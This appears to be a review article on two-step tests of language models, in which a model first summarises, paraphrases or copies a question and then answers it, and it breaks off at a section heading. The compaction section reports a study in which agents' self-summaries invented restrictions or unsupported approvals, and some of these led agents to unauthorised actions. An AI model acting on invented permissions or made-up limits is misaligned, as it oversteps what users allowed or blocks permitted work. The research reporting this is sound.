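# Two-Step Input Transformations as Stress Tests for Instruction-Following Language Models

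## What a two-step transformation test is

A two-step transformation test evaluates a language model in two steps. First, a language model turns the input into a summary, a paraphrase, a translation or a plain copy. The second step is to answer a question using the transformed text, and the tester compares that answer with the known correct one. A good score requires both transforming the text without damaging it and answering from the result, so a wrong answer can come from a failure at either step.

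As of late 2026, there seems to be no standard benchmark for two-step transformations and no published two-step results for that year's strongest models. The evidence comes from systems that compress documents, software agents that summarise their own work, and a few small direct tests, mostly on older or smaller models.

### Models, prompts and scores

A language model continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Pretraining on large bodies of text produces this skill but does not by itself make the model do what a user asks, so developers add a further stage, instruction tuning, in which the model learns from requests paired with good responses. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with Sequential Instructions* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as the ability to execute new tasks that users specify. A model with that ability is called an instruction-following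 language model. The prompt is the text that a person or program gives the model. The context is everything the model can read while it writes, including its own output so far. A model that has just written a summary therefore has that summary in its context when it writes an answer.

Testers often measure such models with multiple-choice benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with listed answer options, each with a label and a text. A typical item looks like this:

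> Which of these is NOT a noble gas? A. Neon B. Argon C. Nitrogen D. Krypton. Reply with the letter only.

The correct reply is C, and a program can grade it, usually by exact match. The program removes stray spaces and punctuation, ignores capitalization, and gives 1 point if what remains equals the expected text and 0 otherwise. "C" and "c." score 1, while "Nitrogen" and "The answer is C" score 0.

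Many evaluators relax the rule. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rephrase and Respond*, accepted a reply that contained the correct answer's wording and no incorrect answer, then checked the results by hand. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, report exact match alongside a score that gives partial credit for shared words. *RECON* (2025), which describes a system that condenses retrieved documents before answering, calls exact match a coarse signal because it does not separately measure whether the answer is faithful to the evidence or whether the evidence was present. This gap is serious in a two-step test because the evidence is rewritten before the model uses it to answer.

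### The formal definition

Let x be the full input: a passage if there is one, the question, the answer options and the reply instruction. A language model applies a transformation T and produces an intermediate text z = T(x). The model under test, M, then gives an answer ŷ in one of two ways:

- ŷ = M(z), when M receives only the intermediate text
- ŷ = M(x, z), when M receives the original as well

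The tester scores ŷ against y*, the correct answer to the original x. If T has changed the question, M can answer the changed question correctly and still score 0. The test is therefore fair only if the transformation can be meaning-preserving, which means that some version of z has the same correct answer as x and keeps everything needed to find it. An instruction to summarise a four-option question in three words would guarantee failures that have little to do with the model.

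Models usually pick their words partly at random, so T(x) can differ from one run to the next. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) represents this with a chain of random variables, X → Z → Y. One model compresses the input X into a text Z, and another produces the answer Y from Z. The paper treats the compressing model as a noisy channel, like a noisy telephone line.

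### Three design choices

Two tests that fit this definition can measure different things, depending largely on how many calls the tester makes to the model, whether the original input stays in context, and which model writes the intermediate text.

In the one-prompt version, a single request covers both steps ("Summarise the question, then answer it"), so the original input stays visible to the model. In the two-call version, the tester sends one request for the transformation and another for the answer. The second request normally omits the original, but the tester can include it, as Deng and colleagues do when they send the answering model both the original question and its rephrasing.

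The number of calls can also affect the quality of the intermediate text. A model that summarises within a longer prompt already has the next request in its context. *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested models that drafted, criticised and revised a summary, either in three calls or in one. GPT-4 then compared each result with a plain GPT-4 summary of the same article. GPT-3.5's first drafts lost 76 of 100 comparisons when written within the single prompt and 66 when written in a separate call. Sun and colleagues suggest that a draft may be weaker when the prompt also asks for a revision. GPT-4's results fit this explanation less well, since its single-prompt drafts won 34 comparisons against its own separately written drafts and lost 26. The experiment had no question-answering step, so it is only indirect evidence about two-step tests, but it is a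 reason not to assume that both versions of a test would produce the same summary.

Whose ability the score reflects depends on which model writes the intermediate text. If the tested model does both steps, the score measures its performance on the whole chain. If another model writes the text, the score reflects more of the tested model's answering ability, though the writer still affects it greatly. He and colleagues tested two-call chains on questions about synthetic patient records. Enlarging the compressing model from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the answering model from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by only 12%.

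Panthi and Abdelfattah show how this affects comparisons between models. They gave 20 models the same 500 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. Each model answered once from the original paragraphs and once from a single stored set of compressed texts, made by a compressor from *RECOMP* (2023) that was trained on HotpotQA. On the original paragraphs, the best model scored 31.8 percentage points higher than the worst. On the compressed texts, the gap between the same two models was 7.8 points, because the weaker one gained 23.8 points and the stronger one lost 0.2. The size of the effect depends on the compressor. Another compressor, EXIT, preserved 83.6% of the original gap. A tester who wants to compare models on summaries written by another system therefore has to give every model the same stored summaries, and should also report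 scores on the original input.

### Why it matters whether the original is visible

When the original question is still in the prompt, the model doesn't have to use the summary it has just written. It can write a poor summary and still answer correctly by going back to the original. A high score in the one-prompt version is therefore weak evidence that the summary was good.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) defines this kind of dependence. A later step in a model's written reasoning depends on an earlier one if deleting only the earlier step leads the model to produce something that is not equivalent to the original later step. For a two-step test, that means deleting the summary and asking for the answer again. This check can miss dependence on an accurate summary, because the original input points to the same answer and deleting either may change nothing.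 Cases in which the two disagree are more informative. If a summary of the noble-gas question has lost the word NOT and the model still answers C, it probably relied on the original question.

When the original is out of view, whatever the summary omits is gone. Information theory has an exact statement of this, the data processing inequality, which Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, apply to summaries. Write I(A; X) for the mutual information between the correct answer A and the input X: the average amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about A. If Z depends on A only through X, then

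I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X).

Rewriting an item cannot increase the information it holds about the answer. With four options in random order, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the correct letter, and the full item is enough to remove both. A summary that keeps the question but drops the options carries 0 bits about the letter, so no model can then do better than guessing, which is right one time in four. If the second step receives the original item X along with the summary Z, the limit is again I(A; X), the information X holds about the answer A, and dropping the options from the summary need not reduce accuracy.

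The inequality limits information, not the accuracy of a particular model. A weak model may extract more from a short, clean text than from ten paragraphs, as the 23.8-point gain on HotpotQA shows. The inequality also doesn't predict which details will be lost. Petrov and colleagues argue that negation, exact values, units and rejected options are among the likely losses, but they don't measure this, and they work for a company that sells an alternative to summaries.

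Researchers have measured what goes wrong in some two-call systems. He and colleagues sorted the errors of their compressing models and found that the compressed text contained a wrong answer in 36.3% of them, contained no answer in 33.3%, and left out details that the answer required in 30.4%. Omission is therefore only part of the problem. A compressing model that is given the question will often try to answer it, and that attempt is passed to the second step. *RECON* reports a hand check of 100 summaries, 14 of which had lost information in a way that could harm the answer.

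"Hidden" also needs a qualification, because most of these systems hide only part of the input. In *Summarize-then-Answer* (Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021), the answering model receives the question word for word but not the original paragraphs. The systems of He and colleagues and of Panthi and Abdelfattah also compress the evidence and leave the question unchanged. Since the question never goes through the first step, their error rates cannot include errors caused by dropping a NOT from it. A test that transforms the whole item, including its options and reply instruction, exposes more parts to damage than these studies did.

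### One question, three damaged summaries

The noble-gas question is too short to need a summary, but its shortness makes it easy to see what a summary can lose. A paraphrase or a careless copy can drop the same parts. The table shows three faulty intermediate texts and how a competent model would probably reply to each if it received nothing else.

| Lost part | Intermediate text | Expected reply | Exact match with "C" |
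|---|---|---|---|
| The word NOT | Which of these is a noble gas? A. Neon B. Argon C. Nitrogen D. Krypton. Reply with the letter only. | A, B or D | 0 |
| The answer options | Which of these is not a noble gas? Reply with the letter only. | A guessed letter, or a request for the list | 1 in 4 for a guess, otherwise 0 |
| The reply instruction | Which of these is not a noble gas? A. Neon B. Argon C. Nitrogen D. Krypton. | "Nitrogen is not a noble gas." | 0 |

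Without NOT, the question has three correct answers, and the answer key accepts none of them. A model that guesses at random will pick C, the keyed answer, a quarter of the time, while one that correctly identifies the noble gases will avoid it. A model might also infer the missing word from the fact that a single-answer question has three right answers, and reply C. This would be a recovery, meaning a correct final answer despite a damaged intermediate text.

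Removing the options doesn't change the chemistry, but the prompt no longer shows that nitrogen is option C. Asking for the list is the sensible response, but it scores 0, which is lower than the expected score of 0.25 for a blind guess.

If only the reply instruction is missing, the model can solve the problem, and does. Strict exact match still scores its answer 0. The looser rule of Deng and colleagues, applied to the names of the gases, would accept "Nitrogen is not a noble gas" but reject "Nitrogen, because neon, argon and krypton are noble gases", since that sentence names incorrect options. The rejection would stand until a person checked the answer.

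A tester who records only final scores would see three zeros, or two zeros and one correct answer reached by luck, and could not tell whether a zero came from a reversed question or a formatting error. In the one-prompt version, the model might write the same three summaries and still answer C correctly each time, because the original question appears just above them. The tester can remove much of this doubt by keeping the intermediate text along with the answer, and more of it by adding control conditions, such as asking the question without any transformation.

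### Where the name comes from

Summarise-then-answer began as a method for building question-answering systems, in a 2021 paper of that title by Inoue and colleagues. The paper covers multi-hop reading comprehension, in which a system has to combine facts from several paragraphs. Inoue and colleagues wanted answers with trustworthy explanations, and reasoned that if the answering component receives only the question and a summary, the answer must rest on that summary. The system first picks the most likely explanation e given the question q and paragraphs p, and then the most likely answer a given only q and e. The summariser and the question-answering model predate general-purpose assistants, and each was trained specifically for its task.

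Part of Inoue and colleagues' evaluation already resembles a two-step test. Crowdworkers judged whether each of 200 summaries contained enough information to answer the question, and the researchers compared those judgements with the system's answers. The system correctly answered 17 of the 55 questions whose summaries the workers found insufficient. Inoue and colleagues attribute such successes to superficial word cues, which means that a system can recover an answer through shortcuts as well as skill.

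The pattern is older than the phrase. Inoue and colleagues credit Camburu and colleagues (2018) and Rajani and colleagues (2019) with similar systems that generated an explanation and then predicted a label from it. Research on other languages had its own version, "translate-test", in which a translation system converts the input and a separate classifier labels the result. Hu and colleagues trace it to work from 2018. They also used the pattern to probe instruction-following models directly. They asked Llama, Mistral and related models, in one prompt, to repeat a multiple-choice question and then answer it, and checked the replies to see which of the two steps each model had carried out.

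### Where the pattern occurs in practice

Retrieval-augmented generation is the most established setting. Such a system searches a document collection and gives the results to a language model, which uses them to answer. *RECOMP* added an intermediate step that compresses the documents into short summaries, aiming to lower running costs with little loss of accuracy. Panthi and Abdelfattah point to similar compression stages in widely used software, including LangChain and Microsoft's GraphRAG. He et al. find the same arrangement in "Deep Research" products, where one model condenses sources and another writes from the condensed text.

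Agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, apply the pattern to their own history. When a long task fills the context, the software has the model write a summary, discards the earlier messages and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, the company's programming interface starts compaction by default at 150,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), and the standard instruction tells the model that it may lose access to the raw history. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* cautions that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps the five most recently accessed files alongside the summary, so the model can still see part of the original. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK AI Security Institute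 (AISI), also offers compaction as an option for long-running agents, according to UK AISI's *Compaction* page. An evaluation that uses this option includes a summarising step, even if its designer did not intend to test one.

The most complete case of a hidden original comes from Chu (2026), who studied agents built on small open-weight models in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* After compaction, the context did not include the user's request either, so the agent knew its task only through its own summary. Chu looked for statements about permissions that the record did not support. On held-out tasks, two AI readers confirmed an invented or overstated restriction in 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% by gpt-oss-20b. Unsupported claims that an action had approval were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%, but some affected what the agents did. When Chu replaced those claims with neutral filler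 and reran the agents from the same point, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in 48 runs on a later set. The first comparison pooled runs after the fact, and the tasks were longer than a benchmark question, but the results show that a first step can add material to the input. A tester who looks only for omissions would miss these additions.

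## How two-step tests differ from single-step robustness checks

In a single-step robustness check, a person, a program or another model changes a benchmark question before the tested model sees it, and the tested model's answers to the original and changed versions are compared. The change, or perturbation, might be a paraphrase, some typing errors or a few stray spaces. The correct answer stays the same, so a model that understands the question should answer both versions alike. Most research on how language models handle reworded questions uses single-step checks, and not all of its results apply to tests in which the model rewrites the question itself.

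### The paired accuracy gap

The simplest check asks each question twice. Let oᵢ be 1 if the model answers the original version of question i correctly and 0 if it does not, and let pᵢ be the same for the paraphrase. Over n questions, the paired accuracy gap is

Δ = (1/n) Σ oᵢ − (1/n) Σ pᵢ

A positive gap means accuracy was lower on the paraphrases. Both averages cover the same questions, so harder topics in one set cannot explain the gap.

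Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, measured this gap for two models of about 7 billion parameters. The test used 300 questions from the easy set of ARC, a grade-school science benchmark, and 299 from its harder "Challenge" set. One model paraphrased the questions while the other answered, and then they swapped roles. The paraphrasing model rewrote only the question and left the answer options word for word the same, so each letter still referred to the same option.

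| Answering model | Question set | Original | Paraphrased | Gap (from unrounded scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ARC-Easy | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC-Easy | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

The gap is a net figure. When paraphrasing changed a result, it usually turned a right answer into a wrong one, but in a sizeable minority of cases it did the opposite. Navarro Carranza doesn't report how many answers changed in each direction, and the gap's statistical significance depends on those counts. A gap of 0.06 on 300 questions is a net loss of 18 right answers. If 24 answers went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed, would give a p-value of about 0.001. If 60 went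 from right to wrong and 42 from wrong to right, the gap would be the same, but the p-value would be about 0.07, and chance would be a reasonable explanation.

### More wordings and more models

A model's answers to two versions of a question give only a rough idea of how it would handle a third. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases for each of almost 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They gave the original questions and the paraphrases to 34 models, keeping the answer options in their original order. On average, a model changed its answer across wordings on 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

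Lunardi and colleagues built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking a wording at random for every question. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 school and professional subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on these mixtures, five scored about the same, and one scored lower. Paraphrasing cast more doubt on the scores than on the ranking of the models, which hardly changed. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that equals 1 when they are identical, stayed above 0.9 on all six benchmarks.

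The same data show why consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy. Among models above 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones also tended to be more consistent (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models, the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent (−0.51). Six of the weakest models had nearly identical scores, averaging 24%, as one would expect if each picked the same option number every time, and a model that did this would pass any test of consistency.

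Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, varied the order of the options as well as the wording. Each question had three wordings, the original and one paraphrase each from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each wording appeared with eight random orders of the options. That makes 24 answers per question. Choi computed the accuracy for each wording over its eight orders, took the standard deviation of the three accuracies, averaged this over all questions and converted the result to a score called XParaCon:

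XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

A one-point increase in the score means the spread between wordings is half as large. On general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 2.186, which corresponds to an average spread of 22 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score of the ten models, 3.428, which corresponds to about 9 percentage points. On mathematics, the spread was about 26 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

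These spreads are larger than a random sample of questions would give. Choi kept a question only if Llama-3.1-8B answered one or two of its wordings correctly in all eight orders and failed to do so for its other wordings. About a third of the 31,610 eligible questions passed this filter. The filter partly explains Llama-3.1-8B's low score, so it would be unfair to use that score to rank it against the other models.

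### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

An accuracy score combines two kinds of variation. Some questions are hard for a model however the tester words them, while others are easy in one wording and hard in another. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate the two with a standard identity, the law of total variance. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let D stand for the question and let P stand for the version of its wording. Then

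Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term, item difficulty, measures how much average results differ between questions, with each question's results averaged over all its wordings. The second, prompt sensitivity, measures how much results vary between wordings of the same question, averaged over all questions. The model's brittleness score is prompt sensitivity's share of the total.

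An invented example with four questions and four wordings shows the calculation:

| Question | Original | Paraphrase | Typos | Extra spaces | Share correct | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.4375 | 0.1094 |

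The item difficulty is 0.1367, the variance of the shares in the sixth column. The prompt sensitivity is 0.1094, the average of the last column. The brittleness score is 0.1094 / (0.1367 + 0.1094), or 44%. The paraphrase changed the result on two of the four questions. The decomposition includes both changes, but the paired accuracy gap for the paraphrase is zero.

In the October 2026 version of *Brittlebench*, prompt sensitivity accounts for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares are upper limits because Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once, so any randomness in a model's answers to an identical prompt counts as sensitivity to wording.

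Repeated sampling deals with this problem. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) collected 20 answers per question with and without a perturbation, and subtracted the change that random sampling alone would produce. They put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of the question, which tests distraction rather than rewording. They found that recent models can also change a lot on some questions when average accuracy changes little. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, gpt-5.4's accuracy fell by 2.1 points overall but by 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-5.5's average accuracy rose by 0.6 points, while its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 12.2.

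### Which changes lower accuracy

Romanou and colleagues sorted their perturbations into four groups. Word-level changes include typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional appeal. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, some limited to changes in vocabulary or syntax and others unrestricted. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

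| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

These are worst cases, so the six word-level changes had more chances to produce a large drop than the three kinds of paraphrase. But the groups also differ on average for Claude Opus 4.5, which dropped 3.2 points over the word-level changes and 0.1 over the paraphrases. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on all three kinds of paraphrase than on the original questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have paraphrased the questions into more standard language, or that models find machine-written text easier.

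A drop in performance counts as a robustness failure only if the perturbation preserved the prompt's meaning. For *Brittlebench*, GPT-5 checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest word-level changes and found that all but five (99.8%) did so. In those five, the change had altered a critical word or symbol, for example by splitting "greater than". Human raters scored about 98% of the paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5, though Navarro Carranza's manual inspection found some machine-written paraphrases that had added or dropped information.

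Rankings were less stable here than in the work of Lunardi and colleagues. A single perturbation changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The two results are compatible because six models from two families can swap places after a small change in score, while Lunardi and colleagues compared 34 models whose average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%.

### What changes when the model does the rewriting

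A single-step check compares M(x) with M(x′), where x′ is a perturbed question that the tester prepares in advance. Every model gets the same x′, and the tester can inspect it first. In a two-step test, the model answers from z = T(x), a text produced during the test. If the tested model writes z, each model answers a different text that nobody has verified beforehand. The single-step check tests one property, invariance, which means that the answer stays the same when only the surface of the question changes. The two-step test also depends on how well the model transforms text, whether it carries out both tasks, and whether it still follows the original instructions at the end.

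The paraphrase studies use safeguards to avoid measuring the first of these abilities. Navarro Carranza's program rejected any paraphrase that was empty, identical to the original or much shorter than it. It retried up to three times, then used the original wording. Choi gave the paraphrasing models the correct answer along with the question, which showed what the new wording had to preserve. A model in a two-step test gets no such help, so the tester records an empty or unchanged paraphrase as a result, whereas a single-step tester would discard it as faulty.

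The other two requirements arise because the model has more to do. In a single-step check, the model can't skip the paraphrase because it is already in the prompt. The tester also attaches the options and the reply instruction to every version. If the model rewrites the whole item in a two-call test, the reply instruction can get lost, as in the noble-gas example. In the one-prompt version, the instruction remains visible, but the model has to apply it to the final answer after writing a paraphrase that needed a different form.

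A model can therefore do badly on a single-step check and well on a two-step task. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki et al., 2025) searched for small edits to task instructions that would do the most damage, such as misspelling "Evaluate" as "Evaluane". It tested Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks. Misspelled instructions reduced the models' accuracy by 7.7% on average. When the model first repaired the instruction and then did the task, with a few examples of such repairs in the prompt, the loss was 1.6%. Replaced words were harder to repair, and the loss fell only from 17.4% to 13.0%. Across both kinds of edit, one round of repair reduced the loss by 42%, and repeated repair by a model fine-tuned for it reduced the loss by 59%. In the first step, the model repaired only the instruction, not the text to be classified.

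Older models provide evidence of the opposite case, where a model can answer a flawed question but may be poor at rewriting it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, added several kinds of error to MMLU questions. All three models they tested, two of them open-weight, coped relatively well with grammatical mistakes, which is a good result on a single-step check. They then tried a two-step procedure, with one call to clean up the question and another to answer it. Only ChatGPT cleaned up the questions well, and open-weight models had particular trouble doing so.

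Choi's work includes an intermediate case, in which three small models were fine-tuned on examples that required them to restate the question, paraphrase it and check that the same option still fitted before answering. All three became more consistent on general knowledge. On mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B also became more consistent, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%.

### Does robustness simply follow from competence?

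Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that robustness needs less separate study than it gets. They claim that a model that has mastered a task will handle it in any wording, and that different perturbations are largely equivalent ways of adding noise. If they are right, one simple perturbation could stand in for all the others, and there would be little reason to build a more elaborate test to measure robustness.

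The study tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, under 24 configurations. The configurations combined two phrasings of the prompt, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings and two temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's word choice is). A question counted as robust only if the model gave the same answer in all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this measure. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time and fully consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. If their errors had fallen at random across configurations, they would have been fully consistent on only 33% to 54%. In an analysis of variance, no single feature of the configurations explained more than about 0.5% of the variation in scores.

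Other studies give this view some support. It predicts the positive correlation that Lunardi and colleagues found among larger models. Zhang and colleagues found that the questions on which irrelevant text changed one model's accuracy were unrelated to those on which it changed another's, as would be expected from arbitrary noise. The average correlation was 0.00 on MMLU-Pro.

The differences between perturbation types in *Brittlebench* are harder to explain by the amount of noise each adds. If that explained them, the types would rank in roughly the same order of harm for every model. But Claude Opus 4.5 lost much more to word-level changes than to padding, and Llama 3.1 8B lost much more to padding. Llama's result doesn't fit the amount of noise well either. Typos, which had a 50% chance of appearing in each word, lowered its score by 9.3 points, while padding the prompt with five quotation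 marks at each end lowered it by 21.6. The noise explanation fits GPT-5 better. Typos and deleted function words lowered its score the most and padding barely lowered it, but every other change lowered it by 3.5 to 5.7 points. Its loss on paraphrases may therefore have little to do with paraphrasing itself.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon et al., 2026) provides a second comparison, with 23 models. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, while rearranging the syntax lowered it by 1.64. This gap is probably inflated, because the synonym version also rewrote the answer options. In one item, "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", which is no longer the name of Maslow's theory. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark where the rewriting left the answer text alone, the losses were much closer, at 3.38 points for synonyms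 and 2.72 for syntax on a score that gives partial credit. Larger models lost more than smaller ones on MMLU, but this is weak evidence against the idea that competence protects a model, because some of the smallest models started near or below chance and had little accuracy to lose. On the study's other two benchmarks, larger models lost less.

The tiny effects in the analysis of variance don't rule out drops as large as those in *Brittlebench*. The effects are shares of the variance in individual right and wrong answers, most of which comes from some questions being harder than others. At 76% accuracy, the MMLU average in the study by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, a 5-point difference between two equally common settings would account for only 0.3% of that variance. Their configurations also left out typos and other word-level edits, the group that hurt Claude Opus 4.5 most. And they report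 a counterexample on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was fully consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%.

Competence is thus a good predictor of robustness across tasks, but the kind of perturbation also matters, and how a model handles typos does not predict how it handles a summary. Two-step tests can still be useful even if the strong form of the argument is right, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tie robustness to competence at a particular task, and the first step is a separate task. A model may answer science questions well and still summarise them unreliably.

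## Failing to carry out both steps

A model told to summarise a question and then answer it may stop after the summary, or skip the summary and answer straight away. These omissions mainly affect the one-prompt version. In the two-call version, the tester's program sends the second request regardless of the first reply, so the model cannot stop halfway. It can still respond to the first request by answering the question instead of summarising it.

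### Following rate and accuracy

Hu and colleagues measure omissions with the following rate, the share of responses that attempt every requested step, whether or not the results are correct. Let aᵢ be 1 if response i attempts the first step and 0 if it does not, and let bᵢ be the same for the second step. Over n responses, the following rate is

F = (1/n) Σ aᵢbᵢ

A response with a careless copy of the question and a wrong answer counts as 1. If a response contains only a correct answer, it counts as 0, although an accuracy score would give it full credit. The two measures can therefore differ widely. When told to translate foreign-language questions into English before answering, a version of Llama-3-8B got 38.5% of the answers right but attempted both steps in only 5.4% of cases.

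The tester has to record both steps for each response, because separate totals don't determine how often the model attempted both. If a model attempts the first step in 33% of responses and the second in 69%, it may have attempted both in as few as 2% or as many as 33%.

A person or program also has to decide whether a response attempts a step. Hu and colleagues read the responses themselves in their smallest experiment. In others, they measured word overlap with a reference text or used GPT-4-Turbo as a judge. A model can be a very lenient judge. In *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o judged that 65.7% of responses to prompts with ten instructions obeyed all ten, while a program that checked each instruction by rule found that 21.3% did.

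### The repeat-then-answer probe

The most direct evidence on skipped steps comes from Hu and colleagues' one-prompt test, which asked models to repeat a question and then answer it. The 100 questions were drawn at random from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of everyday knowledge. Copying is about the simplest first step possible, since the model doesn't have to select or reword anything. The table shows how many of the 100 responses attempted each step. Alpaca is a public dataset of 52,000 instructions with responses.

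| Model | Training after pretraining | Repeated | Answered | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 94 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 41 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Meta's unpublished data | 42 | 89 | 42 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Meta's unpublished data | 89 | 97 | 89 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Meta's unpublished data | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Llama-3-8B-Alpaca | Alpaca | 33 | 69 | 27 |
| Llama-3-8B-Alpaca, sequential | Alpaca with multi-step instructions | 96 | 95 | 95 |

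The models differed in which step they left out. Mistral-7B copied the question and stopped in 88 cases, perhaps because a model without instruction tuning only continues text. Llama-2-13B-Chat answered without copying in 47 cases and never copied without answering. Llama-3-8B-Alpaca answered without copying in 42 cases, copied without answering in 6 and did neither in 25.

A model can have a high following rate and still copy poorly. Hu and colleagues scored the copies with ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences and gives an exact copy a score of 100. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 75 and the sequentially trained model 53, although the two attempted the copy about equally often.

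These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the low numbers don't describe current models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was small even at its release, and it already completed both steps in 97 of 100 cases. Skipping a step is therefore unlikely to cause many errors in the strongest models of late 2026 when the request is short and names two simple steps, though no published test confirms this.

### How training data affect the following rate

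The last three models in the table share the same pretrained base, so their later training must explain the differences between them. Meta has not published its data for that training, so comparing the two Alpaca models is more informative. Hu and colleagues argue that public instruction datasets consist mostly of single tasks and give a model little practice with sequences of tasks. On this account, the model has learned to end its response after completing one task.

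They tested the idea by editing the roughly 40% of Alpaca examples that come with a separate input text. In one version, the instruction began with "First repeat the input, then", and the response began with a copy of the input. In another, the response began with a paraphrase by GPT-3.5-Turbo instead. The table gives Mistral-7B's results on 100 CommonsenseQA questions as percentages, with accuracy first and the instruction-following rate in brackets.

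| Request | Ordinary Alpaca | Alpaca with repeating | Alpaca with paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 61 | 56 | 58 |
| Repeat, then answer | 20 (30) | 64 (99) | 45 (96) |
| Paraphrase, then answer | 21 (35) | 64 (96) | 63 (100) |

With ordinary Alpaca training, asking the model to copy the question before answering reduced its accuracy from 61% to 20%. Skipped steps could explain nearly all of this drop. If the model had kept its 61% accuracy in the 30% of responses that attempted both steps, and scored zero in the rest, its overall accuracy would have been 18%. The model trained on paraphrasing must have lost accuracy mostly for another reason, because it attempted both steps in 96% of cases when asked to repeat the question. Its accuracy was 45% on that task, compared with 58% when it only had to answer.

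The exact levels are somewhat uncertain, since the earlier probe measured a following rate of 45%, not 30%, for a Mistral-7B model tuned on Alpaca. But training on one kind of first step clearly carried over to another, because the model trained only with repetition also followed paraphrasing requests 96% of the time.

Multi-step examples are longer than ordinary ones, so the benefit might have come from more training text. Hu and colleagues checked this on SeqEval, their own set of open-ended requests with several linked tasks, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. With the amount of training text held equal, Llama-3-8B had a following rate of 87.7% after multi-step training and 83.4% after ordinary training. In a second comparison, the following rate was 89.3% when the training examples kept the linked tasks in one request, 57.1% when the tasks were split into successive turns of a conversation,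 and 23.1% when each task became a separate example. The last figure is well below the result for ordinary Alpaca, so splitting the examples may have damaged them, for instance by separating an instruction from the text it referred to. This comparison supports the view that models need to see several tasks in one request, but it probably exaggerates the effect.

### Sequences in which each step needs the last

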